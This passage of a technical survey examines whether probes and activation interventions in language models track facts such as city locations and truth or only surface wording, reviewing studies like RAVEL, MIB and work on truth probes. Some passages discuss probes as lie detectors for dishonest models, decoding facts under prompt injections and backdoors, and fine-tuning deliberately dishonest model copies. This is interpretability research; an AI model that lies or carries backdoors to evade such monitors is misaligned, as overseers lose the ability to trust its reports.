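Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the true list and the probe's list combined. A method that recognised every word but got only three of the six pairings right would score 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored within 10% of the result from prompting the model about the text.

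Random assignment rules out a fixed association between a name and a country, and the stories make it unlikely that the method depends on one sentence pattern. But the pair vectors may record little more than that Alice and Laos belong to the first group in the text. Tang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models seem to link names and attributes by their order of appearance. Such a grouping is information about the described situation, but it is much simpler than a map. The situation in these texts also never changes after it is first described.

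A more demanding test makes the text conflict with what the model tends to answer. Feng and colleagues did this with prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input), backdoors (triggers planted during training) and gender bias. In all three cases, the facts decoded by the probes matched the text better than the model's answers did. The gender case is closest to the example of the milk and the book, because the text may give someone a different job from the stereotypical one. This suggests that the activations at the names and jobs can follow the text even when the final answer follows the stereotype.

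### Two Georgias, and one team with two names

Some names refer to different things in different texts. "Georgia" can mean a country at about 43° east or a US state at about 83° west. If a place probe located each Georgia correctly, it couldn't be relying on the name alone. Some entities also have several names, and a probe should give the same answer for each name.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* tests both situations with five models, including Llama-2-7B and 13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It measures whether activations for mentions of the same entity form a group separate from other entities, rather than applying a place or date probe. The study gives the models each sentence twice and uses the last token of the name the second time, when the model has already processed the words on both sides of the name.

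For each entity, the study groups mentions around the average of that entity's activations. Purity is the share of mentions in the group that refer to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall in the group. The study combines the two into an F1 score, where 1 means perfect separation, and summarises F1 over names of increasing difficulty. A shared name is harder if it refers to several entities about equally often, and an entity with several names is harder if its names differ more in spelling.

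| Llama-2-7B | Shared names | Several names for one entity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

At layer 0, the two Georgias are mixed together, but by layer 8 they are clearly separate. The best layers of the five models scored between about 0.8 and 0.9 for shared names and between about 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with several names. All five beat static FastText vectors and a baseline that gave each distinct name one random vector. The models did worse when an entity's names had little in common. For example, Llama-2-7B had an F1 of only 0.5 for a Spanish basketball team known as both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés.

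This is good evidence that the middle layers don't just copy the spelling of a name, but the baselines used only the words in the name. A sentence about the state may mention Atlanta and one about the country may mention Tbilisi, so vectors averaged over the whole sentence might also separate the two Georgias. The study reduced the activations to 20 dimensions, using the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The scores therefore show that Llama-2 contains directions that distinguish the entities, but not that these are the most prominent differences between its activations.

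Shared names and changed facts complement each other, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Name | Entity | Property | What could still explain a correct probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milk in two places | Same | Same | Different | Words that describe the change |
| The two Georgias | Same | Different | Different | A code for the entity, or the surrounding words |
| Baskonia and Taugrés | Different | Same | Same | A code for the entity |

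A place probe that passed the test on the two Georgias might still have learned a separate longitude for each entity. Separating the entity from its location requires a test in which the same entity moves.

### Moving a real city

None of these experiments applies a place or date probe to a text that moves a well-known city or changes the date of a well-known person's death. The equation for the milk and the book would also work for cities. A text could say that Novosibirsk (83° east) and Nashville (87° west) had swapped places, and then mention each city again. With u as the real longitude and d as the longitude in the story, α and β would again measure how strongly the probe follows each.

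An ordinary place probe might do something odd in this test. Suppose that the activation contains one direction for a city's real longitude and an equally strong one for its longitude in the text. In the probe's training data the two always agree, so ridge regression would give them equal weight, with α and β both at 0.5. For Novosibirsk in Tennessee, the probe would then predict

0.5 × 83 + 0.5 × (−87) = −2

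The probe would put both cities near the Greenwich meridian, even though the activation contained both longitudes. Training two new probes on swapped cities, one to predict the real location and one to predict the location in the story, would show whether the activation contained both.

If a story moved Novosibirsk to Tennessee and an ordinary probe still placed it in Siberia, the result wouldn't count for or against a map. The name alone would give that answer, and a model may well keep the city's real location available while reading a story that contradicts it. If the probe placed Novosibirsk in Tennessee, the name couldn't explain the result, but the word "Tennessee" could. To rule that out, the text would have to mention both regions and pair them with the cities in both ways, as the texts about the milk and the book do.

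An invented town avoids the conflict with a known fact, because the model has no stored location for it. One text could put the town 1,000 kilometres east of Omsk and another 1,000 kilometres west. At Omsk's latitude, the two positions are about 31 degrees of longitude apart, well above the Llama-2-7B probe's typical error of about 8 degrees on real places. The words "east" and "west" could still push the output in the right direction, since they have geographical associations of their own. Varying the distance would help detect this, because a probe that responds only to "east" would give the same longitude for a town 200 kilometres away as for one 2,000 kilometres away.

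## Does a probe read what a sentence says or how it is worded?

A text must use different words or a different word order to state a different fact, so a probe whose output changes with the fact may still be responding to the wording. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Some researchers hope to use these probes as lie detectors, but a detector that responded to phrasing would fail whenever a model phrased its lies differently.

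### True and false statements with the same names

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "The city of Omsk is in Russia". Each city appears in one true statement and one false one, so a probe can't tell from the city's name whether a statement is true. They drew the countries for the false statements at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Otherwise a country with many large cities, such as China, would appear mostly in true statements, and a probe could learn to classify any statement containing "China" as true.

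A small example shows how much this rules out. Suppose a probe adds one number for the city and another for the country. Whatever the numbers are,

score(Omsk, Russia) + score(Nashville, US) = score(Omsk, US) + score(Nashville, Russia)

The true statements are on the left and the false ones on the right. The probe can't rank both true statements above both false ones, and its AUC on the four is exactly 0.5. A linear probe on averaged static word vectors works this way, so it must fail on a perfectly balanced set. If a linear probe on a language model's activations succeeds, the activations must contain information about the combination of city and country.

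A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Texts mention Omsk with Russia far more often than with the United States, so the true pairing is also the more familiar one. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements, and they acknowledge that such probes may track a statement's coherence or its likelihood of appearing in text. Using a single template adds another limitation. If every statement has the form "The city of X is in Y", a probe can succeed by detecting whether Y matches the country the model associates with X. Such a probe couldn't tell whether "Omsk has more people than Tomsk" is true.

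### What "not" does to a familiar pairing

Negation separates truth from familiarity, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but leaves the pairing of names unchanged.

| Statement | Familiar pairing | True |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Omsk is in Russia | yes | yes |
| The city of Omsk is in the United States | no | no |
| The city of Omsk is not in Russia | yes | no |
| The city of Omsk is not in the United States | no | yes |

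A probe that read only familiarity would have an AUC of 1 on affirmative statements, 0 on negated ones and 0.5 on an equal mixture of the two.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network as a probe to separate true from false statements about cities, animals and other topics. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the probe did not generalize to negated versions of the same kind of statement. Researchers have since trained truth probes on affirmative and negated statements together, so that familiarity alone no longer predicts whether a statement is true.

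Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the trained probe or the model's activations were at fault. They trained new probes on the negated statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, the AUC was the same as for the original statements.

Three scores help to separate the two explanations. Let A be a probe's score on new statements in the original wording, B the same probe's score on reworded statements, and C the score of a new probe trained and tested on reworded statements. Then

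A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

A − C measures how much harder the information has become to read, and C − B measures how much is lost by keeping the old probe. Levinstein and Herrmann found a large A − B for negation. Haller and colleagues found that A − C was about zero, though in a different model, and concluded that the loss came from keeping the old probe.

But a retrained probe could also have recovered its score without detecting truth. When every statement contains "not", the familiar pairings are all false, so a probe that detects familiarity only has to reverse its sign to score well. Haller and colleagues also used P(True), a method that prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Researchers can't retrain P(True) to reverse its answers, and its score fell on negated statements. A mixture of affirmative and negated statements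 would have been a better test of the retrained probes.

### Typos, Yoda and translation

Besides negating statements, Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. These other changes keep the meaning, at least in principle. They used four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

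They wanted to know whether truth becomes harder to read as statements look less like training text. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Haller and colleagues checked the measure on OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. Versions of the dataset with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

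All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original wording. The scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for the nonlinear probe on these statements and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model | True and false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
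| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 7B | −1.45 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor lies between −1 and 1. The slopes are therefore useful only for comparisons within the study.

The results for Gemma are hard to interpret, because a flat slope can mean either that a probe is robust or that it never worked well. A linear probe on Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00, so it may have learned nothing. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because of this ambiguity, as its AUC was only 0.59 to begin with.

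Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each version of the statements, so the declines are not simply failures of a probe trained on the original wording. They conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to how statements are worded. However, not every change necessarily left the content intact. A typo can turn "Novosibirsk" into a string that the model doesn't link to the city, and the probe then fails because the model no longer represents which city the statement is about. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although the information may have been easier to read from another layer.

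They tried to rule out a lack of knowledge as the cause by keeping only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, and the decline was just as steep. But the model answered those questions in their original form, and it may have been unable to answer them with a stray symbol after every five characters. Translation lowered the AUC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

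### A probe that survives new questions but not new wording

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger drop. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned an "honest" copy on correct answers and a "dishonest" copy on plausible wrong ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Zolfaghari then trained a linear probe to tell the two copies' activations apart.

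Zolfaghari tested the probe on MMLU questions and on three kinds of paraphrase, which replaced words with synonyms, restructured the sentence, or translated it into another language and back. The table gives the probe's AUC on each test and the AUC of a probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers in the original model.

| Model | Original model | Honest and dishonest copies | MMLU | Paraphrases |
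|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.72–0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54–0.56 |

With 106 questions for each kind of paraphrase, most of these scores are hard to distinguish from chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction depends heavily on the wording of the training questions.

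The MMLU results make that explanation doubtful. The probe was almost perfect on MMLU, even though a physics exam question shares less wording with a TruthfulQA question than a paraphrase of that question does. The amount of rewording also made little difference, since swapping in synonyms hurt the probe's performance as much as translating the question into another language and back.

Another of Zolfaghari's results suggests that a probe may instead be detecting a trace that further training leaves, whatever the data contains. A probe could tell apart two copies of the model trained on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. A probe that detected one copy's trace would work on any question, including those in MMLU, but might fail on a different copy.

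Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and warns that the copies in the paraphrase experiment may have had different training settings from the original copies. If the probe came from one pair of copies and the paraphrase activations from another, the probe could have failed even on the original questions. Testing it on the original wording with the copies used for the paraphrases would show whether it does.

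Zolfaghari found little overlap between the honesty direction and the direction that separates the two unrelated copies, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But each pair of copies could still have its own trace, so the fall from near-perfect to 0.52–0.59 is weak evidence about wording. It is even weaker evidence about truth, because the labels identify which copy produced an activation.

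### Rewording that leaves the answer alone

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes to separate correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers in 11 models, and the probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on unseen questions. For Qwen2-7B, they also tested a probe on reworded answers to unseen questions, and it scored 0.926.

The rewording was very light. Each set of five versions contained the original answer and four copies that began with "The answer is:", "To be precise," "In other words," or "Simply put,". The answer itself never changed, so the probe, which reads the activation at the last token, always read it after the same final words.

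Cho and colleagues describe the result as a 7.2% decline from 0.998, but that is the score on the training data. On unseen questions in their original wording, probes on the same model score about 0.91 to 0.94, so the added openings made little or no difference. Cho and colleagues also found that the activations varied 17 times as much between correct and incorrect answers as between versions of one answer. They take this as evidence that the probe detects correctness rather than style, but correct and incorrect answers contain different words, while versions of one answer share nearly all of theirs. Activations that represented vocabulary would therefore show the same pattern.

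The table compares the three studies.

| | Haller and colleagues | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, 1B to 70B | Five, 1.4B to 9B, trained further | Qwen2-7B |
| Labels | True or false | Honest or dishonest copy | Correct or incorrect answer |
| Rewording | Typos, punctuation, word order, translation | Synonyms, new structure, translation and back | Fixed openings |
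| Probe trained on | Altered text | Original text | Original text |
| Result | Gradual decline from 0.96 or more (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

Cho and colleagues probably got a different result from Haller and colleagues mostly because they reworded the sentences differently. A fixed opening leaves the answer easy to read, whereas typos can damage the words the model needs. Zolfaghari's result differs mainly because of the labels and perhaps the change of copies. Differences between models also matter, as the slopes for Gemma and Llama suggest, but they are unlikely to explain the drop Zolfaghari found, because all five models fell to nearly the same level.

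The three results are therefore compatible. None shows how well a probe for true and false statements, trained on one natural wording, performs on another natural wording of the same facts. Haller and colleagues say such paraphrases are difficult to produce automatically.

Cho and colleagues' tests across datasets come closer, but they also change the topic as well as the wording. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. In the terms used earlier, B was very low and C was almost perfect, so the information was available but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction.

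Training on several datasets raised the average score on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters. It hardly helped the smaller GPT-2 models, which reached 0.50 to 0.56. More varied training examples may stop a probe from relying on clues found in only one dataset, but they can't remove clues that all the datasets share.

### Clues that come with truth in the training data

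One such clue is whether an answer follows instructions. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a true answer is usually also the likely one and the one that follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built three tests in which the likely or instruction-following answer is false.

In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples answered incorrectly under a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the next answer is more likely to be false than true. In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to say it. In the compliance test, the model must answer in a required format, but only the wrong answer is in that format. For example, if the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the options are "(13)" and "[11]".

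The table gives the AUC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that followed the confound instead of the truth would score near 0.

| Probe's training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in a chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
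| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Chat-format facts, plus questions with instructions to answer falsely | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the top two rows use Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish translations, including negated versions. They did very well on the likelihood test, so they don't simply measure how probable an answer is in its context. But they may still measure familiarity, because the examples in the prompt make a wrong answer likely in that context while the correct pairing remains more common in the model's training text.

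Almost every existing probe scored well below chance on compliance. The one exception also scored 0 on persona belief, so it was hardly reliable. Von Klinski and colleagues take the results as evidence that the probes strongly associate truth with following instructions. The brackets may also have contributed, because unless the required format varies, the true answers all end in one kind of bracket and the false answers in another, which a probe reading the last token could respond to.

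The probe in the bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data includes yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the false answer both follows the instruction and is likely. Its perfect scores show that changing the training data can remove a known clue, but they are little evidence about clues nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, another probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but usually ranked false answers above true ones when both followed the same role-play prompt.

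### Pain without the word "pain"

True and false statements can use the same names, but sentences about feelings are harder to balance because people describe pain and sadness with different words. This difference in vocabulary probably helped the averaged word vectors in Barenholtz's reanalysis of the pain detector, since a sentence about a knife slicing into a finger is easy to recognise from the words "knife", "slices" and "finger" in any order.

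The word vectors' AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 means they ranked 12% to 15% of pairs of pain and control sentences wrongly, whereas the language models ranked at most 9% wrongly. This substantial improvement could come from combining the words correctly, or from richer associations for each word, which wouldn't require the model to work out who is hurt.

A pair of sentences with identical words would help to tell these apart:

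- The knife missed the bread and sliced my finger.
- The knife missed my finger and sliced the bread.

Averaged word vectors give both sentences the same score. A probe that consistently ranked the first one higher would have to be using word order, and that result would be much stronger evidence that the activations represent what happened.

Barenholtz found a similar problem with probes for emotions. The test stories were not allowed to name the emotion, but averaging the vectors of their words was still enough to identify it.

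Dot products of static vectors approximate PMI, the measure of word association introduced earlier, so the dot product of a story's average vector with the vector for "grief" is roughly

(1/n) Σ PMI(word i, "grief")

where n is the number of words in the story. Suppose a story of 100 words includes "coffin", "wept", "mourners" and "widow", each with a PMI of 4 with "grief", and the other 96 words have a PMI of 0. These numbers are invented. The average is 16/100 = 0.16, compared with 0 for a story that has none of those words. Banning "grief" removes one word from the sum and leaves the coffin and the mourners in place.

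Banning more words would weaken the clue but couldn't remove it without removing the events, because a story about a death has to mention something that suggests one. Researchers can make the vocabulary less informative by writing stories in which the same events lead to different emotions, such as a funeral that leaves one character grieving and another relieved. If the probe has to identify a named character's emotion, swapping the two names changes the correct answer without changing which words the story contains.

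### Building a test that wording can't pass

To address these weaknesses, researchers should test the probe on reworded statements, using sentence forms absent from its training data. They should also train a fresh probe on the reworded statements, because a low score from the old probe could mean that the information is gone or only that its direction has changed. They need to check that each rewording keeps the meaning and leaves the names intact. All versions of a fact should stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe could memorise "Omsk is in Russia" and recognise it in "Russia contains the city of Omsk".

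The templates need balancing as carefully as the names. Each city could appear with its true country and a wrong one, with and without "not", and with the city or the country mentioned first. That makes eight statements per city, four of them true. The template, the word "not" and the last name in the sentence each fail to predict by themselves whether a statement is true. For chat models, the design could also include statements with an instruction to lie.

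A words-only classifier should be trained and tested on the same statements as the probe. On a perfectly balanced set of city statements, a linear classifier on averaged word vectors will score 0.5 by construction, so it is too easy to beat. A stronger baseline would measure how closely the city and country are associated and reverse the result whenever "not" appears. It could do well on all eight statements without any language model, so even a carefully balanced set may not rule out familiarity as an explanation.

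To test familiarity directly, researchers need statements in which the familiar pairing is false, such as Cho and colleagues' example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. TruthfulQA contains many misconceptions of this kind. In most of Cho and colleagues' comparisons on it, methods based on a model's output scored only 0.44 to 0.64, while their probes did much better. This counts against the idea that the probes simply detect familiar claims. But correct answers about myths often deny something, so words such as "no" and "nothing" could help identify them. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUC of 0.54, which rules out length as the main clue but doesn't show how much a classifier could learn from the vocabulary.

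## Do interventions change one fact or swap the whole entity?

To test whether a language model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Suppose they run "Paris is in the continent of" through Llama-2, replace the activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo", and get "Asia" instead of "Europe". The activation affects the answer, but the model may now also place Paris in Japan and answer that people there speak Japanese. If so, the edit has replaced one city with another, and it is no better evidence of a location code than a probe that recognises the name.

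### What moving a city should change

This kind of edit is an interchange intervention. It takes a base prompt (about Paris) and a source prompt (about Tokyo), and copies part of the source's activation into the base. If the rows of W are k directions at right angles, each of length 1, the edited activation is

h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_Paris + WᵀW h_Tokyo

The part along the k directions comes from Tokyo and everything else stays as it was for Paris. If W covers every direction, the edit is a complete swap.

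The table compares a complete swap with two narrower edits.

| Question about Paris | Before | Complete swap with Tokyo | Only the location moves | Only the longitude answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 2° E | 140° E | 140° E | 140° E |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| Famous tower | Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Skytree | Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower |

All three edits change the longitude, so asking for it doesn't distinguish them. The tower question separates a swapped identity from a moved city, because the Eiffel Tower would still be in Paris if Paris were in Asia. The continent question shows whether the model works out other facts from the location or stores each answer separately.

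### How RAVEL scores an edit

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for finding the part of an activation that controls one attribute of an entity and no others. It covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
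| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

They tested Llama-2-7B on 2,800 of these entities, chosen because the model answered about 95% of the questions about them correctly. The edits changed the activation at the last token of the entity's name. The source prompt could ask about any attribute, or about none, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

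Each edit targets one attribute A and gets two scores:

Cause(A) = how often a question about A gets the source entity's answer

Iso(A) = how often questions about the other attributes keep the base entity's answer, averaged over those attributes

The overall score is their average:

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Here is the score of a complete swap of Tokyo for Paris when the target is the continent.

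| Question | Answer after the swap | Answer that counts as correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (target) | Asia | Asia | 1 |
| Country | Japan | France | 0 |
| Language | Japanese | French | 0 |
| Latitude | 36 | 49 | 0 |
| Longitude | 140 | 2 | 0 |
| Time zone | Asia/Tokyo | Europe/Paris | 0 |

Cause is 1 and Iso is 0/5, so the overall score is ½(1 + 0) = 50%. An edit that changes nothing also scores 50%, because its Cause is 0 and its Iso is 1. A score near 50% can therefore come from replacing the whole city or from leaving it alone, and readers need the separate Cause and Iso scores to tell which happened.

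In practice, a complete swap in Llama-2-7B scored 40.5% on new entities and 39.5% on new prompts, so it must often have produced an answer that was right for neither entity. If the swap gives the source entity's answer with probability p and the base entity's with probability q, regardless of the question, the overall score is at least (p + q)/2. A score of 40.5% then means that at least 19% of the answers matched neither. This is plausible because the edit left the name's earlier tokens in place.

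### Which methods separated the attributes

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to copy. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders divide the activation into features without labels, and a classifier then picks the features that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe searches for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

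The other methods learn from interventions. Masking learns which activation coordinates to copy so that the model gives the source's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions instead of coordinates. The multi-task versions also train on questions about the other attributes, whose answers the intervention should not change.

The table gives percentages. The two columns for cities are from tests on cities absent from training.

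| Method | Overall, new entities | Overall, new prompts | Cities, Cause | Cities, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete swap | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Masking | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
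| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Llama-2-7B was correct about 95% of the time before any edit, so an intervention that changed nothing would have scored about 48%. The sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe scored only slightly higher, and principal components scored lower. Only multi-task DAS combined a fairly high Cause score with a high Iso score for cities.

For interventions, as for probes, it matters whether a test uses new entities or only new prompts. At layer 7, linear classifiers predicted nearly every attribute with 100% accuracy when the entities were familiar and only the prompts were new. For new cities, they got 18% of latitudes and 13% of longitudes right. For new verbs, they got none of the past tenses right, since each verb has its own past tense. A direction that works on familiar entities may therefore depend on a memorised list.

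The scores for each attribute of new cities are more informative about the supposed map.

| Attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
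| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

The DAS edit for country came close to swapping the whole city. It changed the country 84% of the time, but the other attributes kept their values only 30% of the time. With multi-task training, the other attributes kept their values 83% of the time, but the edit changed the country less often.

The latitude results are some of the best causal evidence that Llama-2-7B represents more than the city's identity. Intervening on the directions found by multi-task DAS moved the model's latitude answer to within 2 degrees of the source city's in 48% of cases, while 91% of the other answers stayed the same. A complete swap would have changed the other answers too. But the smallest subspace that Huang and colleagues tried had 32 directions, and subspaces with 512 or 2,048 usually did better. A latitude axis needs only one direction, so the others could hold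 separate codes for countries or regions.

### Attributes that stayed entangled

With ordinary DAS, editing any attribute of a city tended to change its continent and time zone too. Multi-task training mostly removed this effect. The wording of the answers could explain part of the effect, since time zones such as "Asia/Tokyo" usually begin with the name of the continent. An edit that makes the model more likely to write "Asia" would affect both answers, whether or not the model represents time zones.

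Country remained hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude, even with multi-task training. The average Iso can hide this, because a score of 91.4% over five attributes is possible even if longitude keeps its value only 57% of the time, as long as the other four never change. One would expect latitude and longitude to be entangled if the model stored position as a single code, but the entanglement could also result from the two questions having similar wording and numerical answers.

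A model could use a map without storing a city's attributes separately. If Llama-2 worked out a city's continent from its position, changing the position should also change the continent, but that would lower the Iso score. All six city attributes in RAVEL depend at least partly on location, so moving a city would look much like swapping it for another. RAVEL is a good test of whether the model stores attributes separately, but testing whether it uses a map would require questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower, whose answers should stay the same when the location changes.

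Entangled attributes may also be easier to separate in later layers. For the country of a city, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of 32, where the overall score was highest. Directions found in the early layers didn't work on new cities.

The results for time are much weaker. Multi-task DAS changed a new laureate's birth year to the source's in only 2.0% of cases and the award year in 4.0%. On familiar laureates with new prompts, the rates were 12.3% and 27.4%. Huang and colleagues don't mention accepting near misses in years, so the test may be too strict. The choice of directions probably isn't the main problem, because the principal-components edit carried over a new laureate's country of birth 70% of the time but the birth year only 2.3%. Much of the information about dates may lie in other tokens or layers.

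### Tests on other models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeated part of RAVEL on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using only the country, continent and language of cities. In half of the examples the question is about the edited attribute, so the answer should change, and in the other half it should stay the same. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in per cent.

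| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Masking, coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Masking, principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Masking, sparse autoencoder | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Complete swap | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

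Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be separated. The results for continent fit that conclusion, but the evidence for country is modest, since DAS beat a complete swap by only 11 points on Llama-3.1 8B.

Shared values can raise these scores, as with the swap's 62% for continent. Many pairs of cities are on the same continent, and if both are in Europe, "Europe" is the correct answer whether or not the edit had any effect. Researchers can avoid this by using only pairs that differ on every attribute in the test, or by reporting the score of an edit that does nothing.

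Shared values matter even more in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). Chaudhary and Geiger tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse, for 40 cities with one-token names. The table shows their results at layer 1 for masking on the activation's coordinates, DAS, and the best of four sparse autoencoders (one from OpenAI).

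| Target | Method | Country correct | Continent correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Country | OpenAI autoencoder | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Country | DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| Continent | Coordinates | 97 | 48 | 72 |
| Continent | OpenAI autoencoder | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| Continent | DAS | 99 | 94 | 96 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the autoencoders struggle to match the ordinary coordinates, but neither may have separated country from continent. Suppose a little under half of the pairs share a continent. When the target was the country, a complete swap would get every country right and almost half of the continents, for an average of about 73%. When the target was the continent, an edit that did nothing would get the same score. Consistent with this, the coordinate method selected 89% of the coordinates when the target was the country and 12% when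 it was the continent.

DAS clearly did separate country from continent, but the test data contained new pairs of the same cities. There were only 40 cities to tell apart, and GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers. The result shows that some directions control the country and others the continent for those cities, but not that the same directions would work for other cities.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B. Multi-task DAS was only 14.3% accurate on held-out data. *MIB*'s 70% for language on the same model isn't comparable, because half of *MIB*'s examples require the answer to stay the same.

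Li and colleagues then checked which pairs of cities gave the expected answers when the edit went in either direction. Only about 10% did, and most of these came from one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, where the edits worked about 98% of the time. They infer that the directions capture a few large language groups, not language in general.

The evidence may be weaker than that. If people in both cities speak English, the expected answer is "English" with or without the edit, so a direction that has no effect would also pass the test. If English were the language of a quarter of the cities and Spanish of a fifth (invented figures), pairs that share one of those languages would make up 0.25² + 0.20², or about 10% of all pairs. The multi-task training may have kept the other attributes unchanged mainly by finding directions that change very little.

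### Editing the time neuron

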